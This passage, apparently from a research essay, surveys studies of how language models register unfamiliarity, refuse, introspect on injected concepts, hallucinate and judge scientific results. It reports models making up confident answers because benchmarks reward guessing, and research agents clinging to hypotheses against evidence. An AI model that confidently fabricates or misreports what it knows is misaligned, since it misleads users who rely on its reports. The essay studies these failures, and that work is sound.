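Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside the network for the source of such judgements. They used sparse autoencoders trained on activations from the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector of activations as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers can often work out what a direction represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

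The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. Then they scored each direction by

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

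Each direction's score is the share of unknown names it responds to minus the share of known ones, so a direction that responds to 80 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.75. To find a general signal, the researchers looked for the direction with the highest minimum score across the four types of name. In the smaller model, this direction responds to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers found a matching direction for known names by reversing the subtraction.

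A direction can track ignorance without affecting the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues tested its effect by adding the "unknown" direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. The 2-billion-parameter model then refused almost every question. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals. When asked about Wilson Brown, an invented player, the unmodified model declined to answer, but with the "known" direction added it made up a fact about him.

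The added vectors were about twice the usual size of the activations, which is a drastic intervention. In a gentler and more convincing test, the researchers altered the weights so that the network could no longer write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Steering had similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Part of the effect works through how the model recalls facts. When the model answers a question about a player, some of its attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) retrieve facts from the position of the player's name. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names, and adding the "unknown" direction makes them attend less even to famous ones.

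The directions came from the base model, whereas chat models learn to refuse in fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore appears to produce a signal of unfamiliarity, at least for names, which fine-tuning then connects to refusals. This also suggests why a base model might make up a birthplace even when its activations contain that signal.

The connection to what the model reports about itself is weak. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name, the model favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this preference only slightly. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found another direction that separated correct from incorrect answers before the model began to write them, with an AUROC of 0.732. This direction also responds to text such as a news report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation, so it may partly represent uncertainty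 as a subject.

### Refusal by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, using 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, and checked the result by changing the features in the original model.

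Researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised for finding no record of him. But when they removed the chat formatting and had it complete a sentence about him, it gave his sport as pickleball. A newspaper sentence like that would usually name a sport, so a text predictor should produce one. This shows how formatting changes a fine-tuned model's response, though a true base model might behave a little differently.

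The mechanism has three main parts:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. An unfamiliar name such as Batkin leaves these features on, and "unknown name" features strengthen them.
3. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". However, boosting the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be strong to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying results for about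 a quarter of prompts, and they publish selected successes, so the study does not provide an error rate.

This design avoids part of the problem with detectors. The model treats a name as unknown unless something marks it as known, so it does not need a description of every unknown person. However, the design relies on the assumption that recognising the name means knowing the answer.

That assumption fails in one of the study's examples. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the unmodified model replied that it could not confidently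 name a paper.

A model can also be wrong about an entity it recognises. An undated Effective Altruism Forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering with the entity features still works on this false answer.

The uranium report would probably cause the same kind of failure as the question about Karpathy. Uranium, neutrons and barium were familiar to chemists in 1938 and only the relation between them was new, so a signal that responds to unfamiliar names would not be triggered.

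### Facts from after the knowledge cut-off

Ferrando and colleagues tested their directions on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training cut-off. In several models, the "unknown" directions were more active on these titles and the "known" directions were less active. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, since song titles often reuse common phrases.

An obscure song from ten years earlier could produce the same response, so this result does not show that the models can date a song or recognise it as new. The question about Lionel Messi's current team would be a harder test because his familiar name could suppress an appropriate refusal, judging by the Karpathy example.

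A model's activations carry some information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov (2026), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn, each covering a different set of about 2,600 entities, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell entities in the first dataset from those in the last. The probe was more than 90 percent accurate on entities kept out of its training.

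This result concerns two sets of facts that the model had learned, and an event after the cut-off belongs to neither. To test whether a model distinguishes such events, researchers could match reports of events just before and just after the cut-off by subject, style and the fame of the people involved. A probe would have to separate the two groups without relying on names or dates. If it succeeded, researchers would still have to show that the model used the same information in its answers.

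### Concepts inserted into the activations

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's activations directly, without putting anything unusual in the text, and asked whether the model could tell. No document in a training corpus can put a model in that state, although a document can describe it.

The experiment worked as follows:

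1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to tell them about a word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The remainder is a vector that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that researchers may insert "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the vector to the activations while the model reads the end of the prompt and replies.

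A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect something, identified the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where a model writes "dust" and then infers what had happened from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when the vector was inserted at the most favourable strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The models Anthropic had released raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an inserted vector, but their true false alarm rate could still be above zero. If it were 3 percent, 100 trials would produce no false alarms about 5 percent of the time.

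Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations. Inserting a vector did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so it was not just making the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. The model also still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials when the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept after answering "no", so it did not need to claim it had detected a thought in order to write about an inserted concept such as dust.

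The inserted concepts and their vectors were familiar to the model. Random vectors, which need not correspond to any concept, are closer to something unprecedented. Opus 4.1 detected these in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much larger than the concept vectors used in the main test. When it did, it attributed them to things like mirrors, water and Pennsylvania, with no apparent pattern.

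Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models also often seem to detect an inserted concept without reliably naming it. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Bruner and Postman's subjects went through a similar stage, when they could tell that a playing card was wrong but not how.

Most of this depends on asking the model the right question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 20 percent of ordinary trials and 42 percent of trials with an inserted concept. Only 2 of the 50 replies in the second group suggested that it had identified the concept. Scientists who miss an anomaly usually had no warning of it, so this result is more relevant than results from more specific questions.

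In another experiment, Lindsey did not tell the model about insertions. He placed an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. But if he had also inserted the vector for bread into the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model compares its reply with its earlier activations. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a model can notice a mismatch between expectation and observation, although the model was judging its own reply rather than a report about the world.

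These abilities depend heavily on training after pretraining. The base models that Lindsey tested often claimed to detect insertions that had not happened, and overall, none correctly detected real insertions more often than it raised false alarms. Some chat models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection is strongest when a model plays the assistant character it learned in later training, and concluded that this training largely brings out the ability.

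A model can detect something internally even when it reports detecting nothing. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers inserted a concept while a model processed earlier text and asked about it afterwards. The model wrote that it had detected nothing, but when the researchers translated its intermediate activations into the words those activations favoured, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with a 0.6 percent increase in false positives. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect how the model reports what it has detected.

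Direct training helps even more. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to report concepts inserted at a single token. Its accuracy on concepts absent from the training rose from 0.4 to 85 percent, and its false alarm rate fell from 6.7 percent to zero. However, like the image model that learned to reject handwritten digits, it had been trained on the same kind of anomaly it was tested on.

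### Why models guess

Language models often make things up, which is puzzling if their activations carry signs of ignorance. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

A base model can register this sort of ignorance in its probabilities without showing it in the text it writes. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may give each date a probability of about 1/365, which is a fair estimate of its uncertainty. But software then picks one date, and the reader sees a specific and probably false claim. Asking the same question several times would reveal the uncertainty, because the answers would differ.

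Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining should produce such errors even if every statement in the training data is true. They consider a classifier that uses the model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from false ones, and show that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at one threshold and tends to be small after ordinary pretraining. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is also tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model cannot tell true dates from false ones at all, its misclassification rate is close to one half, and almost every date it produces will be wrong.

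They also estimate a model's error rate from the facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating unseen events. When many things have turned up just once in a sample, many more probably haven't turned up at all.

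False answers are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers in a table, do arithmetic with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make up an answer, but it would be a poor model of human writing.

Later training sometimes teaches a model to admit ignorance, as the refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku show. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while an admission of ignorance scores zero, so a developer who wants high scores should want a model that guesses.

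Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing a birthday loses almost 9 points on average.

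Benchmarks give models an incentive to guess, but counting how they award points does not show how much of a model's guessing results from that incentive. Companies also train models on private data with their own rewards. Researchers could test the explanation by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with ordinary marking and one with penalties for wrong answers, and comparing how often each said it did not know the answer to questions of a new kind.

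Penalties for false answers also require someone to know which answers are false. An earlier theory of hallucination, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024), avoids that requirement by counting a statement as a fact if it could occur in the distribution of documents. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under this definition, a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. If no document of 1938 could have described fission, a model of that year that proposed it would be hallucinating, just as it would if it proposed nonsense about uranium.

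## Whether a language model can tell a discovery from an error

A model that flagged the uranium report would still have to determine whether the barium came from the uranium or from a contaminated sample. The report would look equally strange in either case, and even Hahn and Strassmann were not sure which it was.

### Two explanations for one improbable report

A model can't tell a discovery from an error by surprisal alone, because surprisal comes from a single probability that adds together all the ways a report could arise. Suppose a model gives a report of barium a probability of 1 in 1,000. Nine-tenths of that probability might come from contamination and one-tenth from a real effect, or the other way round, and the surprisal would be the same.

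To choose between the explanations, one has to ask how well each accounts for the evidence. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give the standard rule, Bayes' theorem, in the form

*P*(*h* | *e*) ∝ *P*(*e* | *h*) × *P*(*h*).

The probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing evidence *e* is proportional to its probability before seeing *e* multiplied by the probability of *e* if *h* is true.

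Suppose contamination starts out 999 times as likely as a real effect, and the chemists repeat the test with fresh materials. A repeat would find barium 95 percent of the time if the effect is real and 10 percent of the time if the cause was contamination. Each repeat that finds barium then multiplies the odds of a real effect by 9.5. The probability of a real effect is about 46 percent after three such repeats and about 89 percent after four.

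This assumes that contamination happens independently each time. If every sample had touched the same dirty bottle, a fifth or sixth repeat would add very little evidence, and the chemists would need a different kind of test, which an explanation can suggest. If the uranium nucleus had split, the two fragments should fly apart with great energy, and physicists soon detected them.

Floridi and colleagues argue, much as Sutton does, that a language model on its own generates candidate explanations without checking them. But people can put the results of repeated tests in a prompt, so it is still worth asking whether a model would use them well.

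### What happens to improbable papers

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, examined how improbable real papers were to language models and what happened to those papers afterwards. They computed the perplexity of the abstracts of more than two million papers published just after the training cut-offs of five open models. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits per token, so an average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8 and 4 bits gives 16.

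Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity on average, as did papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising. But in the natural and social sciences, the odds of a paper appearing in the top 5 percent of journals by impact factor rose by at least 72 percent for each unit increase in the logarithm of perplexity. The odds of it appearing in the bottom 5 percent also rose, by at least 65 percent. A high score suggests that a paper is more likely to end up at one extreme, but gives almost no indication of which. Zhang and Evans write that "surprise alone is insufficient for predicting success".

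Journal prestige is also a poor measure of truth, since both lesser and famous journals publish sound work and mistakes. Most of the relationships are weak, too. In a sample of 8,005 conference papers, the correlation between log perplexity and reviewers' average rating was as low as 0.03 for some models, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings.

Wording may explain some of what remains. Zhang and Evans found that replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. They take this as evidence that perplexity reflects meaning, but a shift of that size could matter when the correlations are so small. In their example, an abstract on glass-forming materials, the token "distort" had a probability of about two in a million, or a surprisal of 19 bits. The token begins the phrase "distortions-sensitive", which is odd English regardless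 of the finding it describes.

### Choosing the real result

Having a model compare two versions of the same text removes much of the wording problem. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used this approach in BrainBench, a test based on abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, an increase might become a decrease, or two brain regions might swap roles.

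The models and 171 neuroscientists had to pick the real abstract from two versions. For each model, the researchers computed the perplexity of both versions and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The models were right 81.4 percent of the time on average, and the neuroscientists were right 63.4 percent of the time. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2 percent.

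Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than their chat versions. When the models saw only the sentences containing the results, their accuracy fell sharply, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

A model might do well because it had already read the papers. Luo and colleagues checked this in three ways:

1. They compared each text's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. A text that compresses badly but has a low perplexity was probably memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not.
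2. They compared abstracts from early and late 2023, since earlier ones had more chance of leaking into the training data. The models did no better on the early ones.
3. They trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and every test item. It still beat the experts.

The zlib check is weak on its own. For models with known training data, articles inside and outside that data had very similar ratios, so the check could easily miss a paper that appeared once in the training data. The model trained from scratch is much better evidence.

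The result also held on 100 more test items written by GPT-4. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. People don't learn neuroscience from reversed text, so good scores don't necessarily mean that a model thinks about an experiment as a neuroscientist would. But reversed text contains the same findings, so a model could still learn which results tend to follow from which methods.

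### Results that overturned expectations

BrainBench's scoring rule always selects the less surprising abstract, which is the one with the lower perplexity. If an experiment overturned what earlier literature had made likely, the rule would select the false abstract. Given the uranium report and a version with "radium" in place of "barium", it would select the radium version. A score of 81 percent therefore shows that most new results in neuroscience fit the patterns of earlier work, but not that a model could identify a real result that broke them.

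A related problem is that BrainBench's answer key treats the published result as correct, but some published results are mistakes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that individual studies are noisy and sometimes impossible to replicate. A model that rightly rejected a mistaken result would be marked wrong.

Some evidence favours the models. The abstracts that were hard for models were mostly different from those that were hard for neuroscientists. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. People sometimes guess, which explains part of this gap, but it suggests that a result can surprise specialists and still be fairly predictable from the literature as a whole.

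A more direct test would use experiments whose outcomes experts had confidently predicted. Researchers would select those where the published result contradicted the prediction, then separate the results that later held up from those that failed to replicate. A model able to tell discoveries from errors should prefer the published result in the first group and the altered version in the second. A model choosing by perplexity alone would probably prefer the altered version in both.

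Even so, Luo and colleagues found that models were more often right when the two perplexities were further apart. Models therefore rarely reject a real result confidently, and when they do, the result might be worth checking for both mistakes and discoveries. Luo and colleagues also warn that scientists may abandon studies when their predictions conflict with a model's, although some of those studies might lead to a breakthrough.

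### Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

One can also ask a model to judge an idea as a reviewer would, instead of computing perplexity. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such judgements with those of a very large group of scientists in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

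The researchers sent each paper's authors five of these ideas. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered an idea's novelty and feasibility, the probability that it was true, and how willing the scientist would be to adopt it.

When language models rated the same ideas, the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models gave most ideas similar scores, a little above the middle of a scale from 1 to 9. Telling them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33.

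Bao and colleagues also tested whether various methods could pick which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel. Perplexity, averaged over four base models with about 7 billion parameters each, did little better than chance, as did counts of rare word sequences and measures of distance from the original puzzle. Evans worked on both this study and the one on published papers, and the two results are compatible. Perplexity may be weakly related to surprise across a million papers and still be no use for choosing between two ideas. Also, language models had written all the ideas, so very few would have been improbable to a similar model.

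The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the scientists' preferences. It learned to give each idea a score *r*, so that the probability of a scientist preferring idea *a* to idea *b* was roughly

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)).

If one idea scores 1 point higher than the other, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the scientist prefers it. The table shows how often different judges picked the idea the scientist had rated higher.

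| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed 61 percent of the time about which of two papers was better. That is a different task, so the comparison doesn't show that the trained models are better judges than people. But the results suggest that scientific taste is regular enough for a model to learn part of it from examples, including some of what Collins and Thorne think physicists learn by talking to one another.

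Nobody tested the ideas, however, so a model trained on these ratings learns what scientists currently find novel or believable, which may differ from what is true. A model trained on the ratings of nuclear chemists in 1938 would presumably have given a low score to the suggestion that uranium could split. Bao and colleagues similarly write that it is harder to capture how a field's taste evolves than what it is now.

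The scientists also preferred safe ideas. A higher probability rating raised their willingness to adopt an idea about two and a half times as much as a higher novelty rating did (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). They rated ideas that resembled their own work as more probable and less novel, and were more willing to adopt them. This caution may be sensible, since most unlikely ideas are wrong and experiments cost money, but models trained to agree with experts will learn it too.

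### Null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. It is often the first explanation to consider when a striking result might be a fluke. It can also be the discovery itself, as when physicists failed to detect the ether.

Bao and colleagues found that people infrequently proposed null hypotheses, and that every model did so even less often, including two systems that could search the web. Their summary makes the slightly stronger claim that no model spontaneously proposed one. The models were not instructed to suggest null hypotheses, so the study does not show that they are unable to.

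Published text gives models few examples of null results to learn from. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 and found that about three-quarters contained no null claim. Failed experiments often go unpublished. A model that learns from the published record may therefore underestimate how often a promising effect turns out not to be real, which it would need to know to recognise an error.

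### Bayesian surprise

One way to look for important surprises is to measure how much a result changes a model's beliefs. A convincing report of barium should change several beliefs about chemistry, while a misprint changes none, even though its surprisal is high.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built this idea into a system that explores datasets without a research question from a user. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) helped to develop it. For each hypothesis, the system does the following:

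1. Ask a language model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, and count the "true" answers, *k*₁.
2. Have the model plan an analysis of the data, write the code and run it.
3. Show the model the results, ask the same question *n* times again, and count the "true" answers, *k*₂.
4. Convert the counts into two probability distributions, one for the belief before the results and one for the belief after them, and measure the distance between them.

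The distributions belong to the Beta family, which describes uncertainty about a proportion:

before: Beta(1 + *k*₁, 1 + *n* − *k*₁)

after: Beta(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂, 1 + 2*n* − *k*₁ − *k*₂).

The average of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both parameters. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the analysis and once out of 10 afterwards. The distribution is Beta(9, 3) before the analysis, with an average of 0.75, and Beta(10, 12) afterwards, with an average of about 0.45.

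Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For a belief *θ* with density *p*₁ before the results and *p*₂ after them,

surprise = ∫ *p*₂(*θ*) log₂ [*p*₂(*θ*) / *p*₁(*θ*)] d*θ*.

In this example it comes to about 3.5 bits. The system counts a result as surprising only if the average belief also crosses or reaches 0.5, which it does here. If the model had answered "true" all 10 times after the analysis, its average belief would have risen from 0.75 to 0.86, and the result would not have counted.

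This rule can miss large changes in strong beliefs. The new average is at or below 0.5 only if *k*₁ + *k*₂ is no greater than *n*. If all ten answers before the analysis were "true", all ten afterwards would have to be "false" for the result to count as a surprise. A result that changed nine of the ten would not count, although changes that overturn a unanimous belief are the kind one would most want to find.

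The system builds a tree of follow-up hypotheses and favours branches that have already produced surprises, while still trying some that it has barely explored. Agarwal and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, allowing 500 hypotheses for each. It found between 5 and 29 percent more surprises than other search methods.

They also asked people with graduate training in science or engineering to judge hypotheses from four of the datasets. The judges were surprised by 67 percent of the hypotheses from searches guided by Bayesian surprise, but by only 11 percent when the search instead rewarded the model for answering that a hypothesis was surprising. Comparing a model's answers before and after the evidence was therefore a much better guide to what surprised the judges than asking the model directly.

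Yet Bayesian surprise has much the same problem with errors as surprisal. It measures how much the results changed the model's beliefs, and a mistaken analysis can change them too. Agarwal and colleagues had people check 175 analyses of one dataset, and about 98 percent were valid and correctly coded. But correct code can still find a pattern that arose by chance. If someone tests 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 25 will appear true, and a search for surprises will tend to select them. The obvious precaution is to check each surprise on data the search has not used.

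The surprises more often counted against a hypothesis than for one. In those cases, the data failed to support a claim that the model had treated as true. So even a model that seldom proposes a null hypothesis can arrive at one by testing a positive claim that fails.

### From noticing to explaining

An anomaly in a laboratory experiment may be only a mistake. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, removed that possibility by testing models on formal systems, where the same rules always give the same answer. Their test, Elenchos, gives a model a reference system, such as the lambda calculus, and a second version whose rules may have been altered. The model has to decide whether the rules differ and, if so, work out how.

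The lambda calculus is a minimal language for defining and applying functions. Its central rule replaces a function's variable with the function's input, so applying λ*x*. *x x* to *a* gives *a a*. Suppose the altered system gives *a x* instead. This result proves that something has changed, but the new rule might replace only the first *x*, or every *x* except the last. Applying λ*x*. *x x x* to *a* would distinguish them, because the first rule gives *a x x* and the second gives *a a x*. Finding the change therefore requires thinking of both rules and of a case where they give different results.

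Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify what had changed. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Allowing more reasoning helped only modestly, though the researchers regard that finding as preliminary. The gap between detecting a change and identifying it fits Zahavy's view that finding a conflict is easier than inventing its solution. But working out an altered rule is a much more limited task than inventing general relativity. Comparing the models' results with human scores on the same problems would show how much of the gap is specific to models.

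*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that models can do well when they are given candidate explanations and only have to choose the best one.

Real experiments also require changing one's mind. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025) describes a simulated genetics laboratory in which generative AI investigated a problem whose solution had been worthy of a Nobel Prize, but made only incremental discoveries. According to *Does GenAI lack human creativity to achieve scientific discovery?*, a post about the study, ChatGPT-4 proposed five hypotheses, designed all 12 experiments at once and confirmed every hypothesis with high confidence. Many human participants began with exploratory experiments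 and used the results to revise their ideas. Newer models may have the same problem. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the materials scientist N. M. Anoop Krishnan describes AI research agents that kept to a hypothesis despite clear evidence against it. His team had connected one of them to an atomic force microscope so that it could collect its own data.

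AutoDiscovery's model did change its answers when it was given results that contradicted them. This may be because it was asked about each hypothesis separately, while an agent is also carrying out a plan. Researchers could test this by giving an agent's evidence to a fresh copy of the same model, without the plan, and asking whether the hypothesis still holds.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha tried to recreate Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, without letting a model draw on its knowledge of the answer. Kepler had made the discovery by analysing Tycho Brahe's observations. He rejected a circular model of Mars's orbit that missed some of them by about eight arcminutes, because he thought Brahe too careful to have made errors that large.

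Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star, as seen from a planet like Earth. The data contained about 15,000 observations, roughly ten times as precise as Brahe's. Panchekha changed the orbits slightly so that ChatGPT Pro could not recognise them, removed the labels and told it that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. He also told it that the underlying pattern was simple and almost geometrical.

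After 67 minutes, the model had reached something like a Sun-centred system made of circles, but had not found the elliptical orbits. It noticed a small regular variation in the data for the Sun, which came from the elliptical shape of the simulated Earth's orbit. Panchekha had warned it that the equipment was "finicky", but it correctly concluded that the variation was probably real and not an instrument fault. It could not explain the variation, so it described it as a "breathing" motion.

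Panchekha then told the model that the answer was a combination of two ellipses seen through a spherical projection. After another 41 minutes, it judged this answer well supported and better than its own, though it could not fully reconstruct the projection. He suspects he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. This was a single attempt with one model, which may have been deferring to the answer it had just received. Giving it a plausible wrong answer in a second attempt would show whether it could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

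## What models trained only on old text make of later events and discoveries

Panchekha disguised his planets as a nanocircuit because ChatGPT's training text included material about Kepler. Tests of modern models on past discoveries all have this problem, called contamination, in which the training text already contains the answer. A vintage model should avoid it because its training text ends before the discovery.

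In the best-known test of this kind, proposed by Demis Hassabis, a model trained only on text up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed this "Einstein Test" in New Delhi in February 2026 as a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Passing would be strong evidence that a model can make discoveries its training text does not contain, but failing would be much weaker evidence that it cannot, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

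The cutoff year also matters, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to calculate how far the Sun's gravity should bend starlight. A corpus that ran to 1911 and included the German journals would contain the idea that Zahavy regards as the jump. A model trained on it would mainly have to work out the consequences, which Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly do. A test of the jump itself would need a corpus that stops before the 1907 paper.

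### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers try to hide the answer from an existing one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt with an open OpenAI model of 20 billion parameters. The model was given two rival proposals and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the accepted picture. For relativity, the alternative was Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether. The test covered three real episodes and two invented ones, with 12 trials per episode in each condition. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

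| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and fit to data hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model's overall accuracy fell to chance. Relativity was the exception because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whichever letters are used.

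Memory can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell from 83 to 25 percent on invented episodes, which no history book describes, when the names were hidden. Names carry meaning that helps with the reasoning, so hiding them makes a problem harder as well as less familiar. A failure on any disguised problem, including Panchekha's, is therefore difficult to interpret.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 does not solve the problem either. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably keep out later knowledge.

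Another option is to test modern models on papers published after their training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) describes such a test, using research tasks drawn from 30 papers, and concludes that AI agents falter when they cannot rely on their training data. However, some of the cut-off dates are only estimates. Most new papers are also unremarkable, and it may take years to learn which of the remarkable ones are right, whereas researchers already know this about a discovery from 1915.

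### Surprisal before and after the cut-off

Levine and colleagues gave talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text was supposed to end with 1930, nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Average surprisal rose after the cut-off, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise with TypewriterLM, a vintage model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Their test used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, spanning 1700 to 2025. The table gives average surprisal in bits per byte before and after each model's cut-off. GPT-1900 is a smaller vintage model built by Michael Hla, and Llama 3.1 is a modern model with 8 billion parameters.

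| Model | Cut-off | Events before | Events after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
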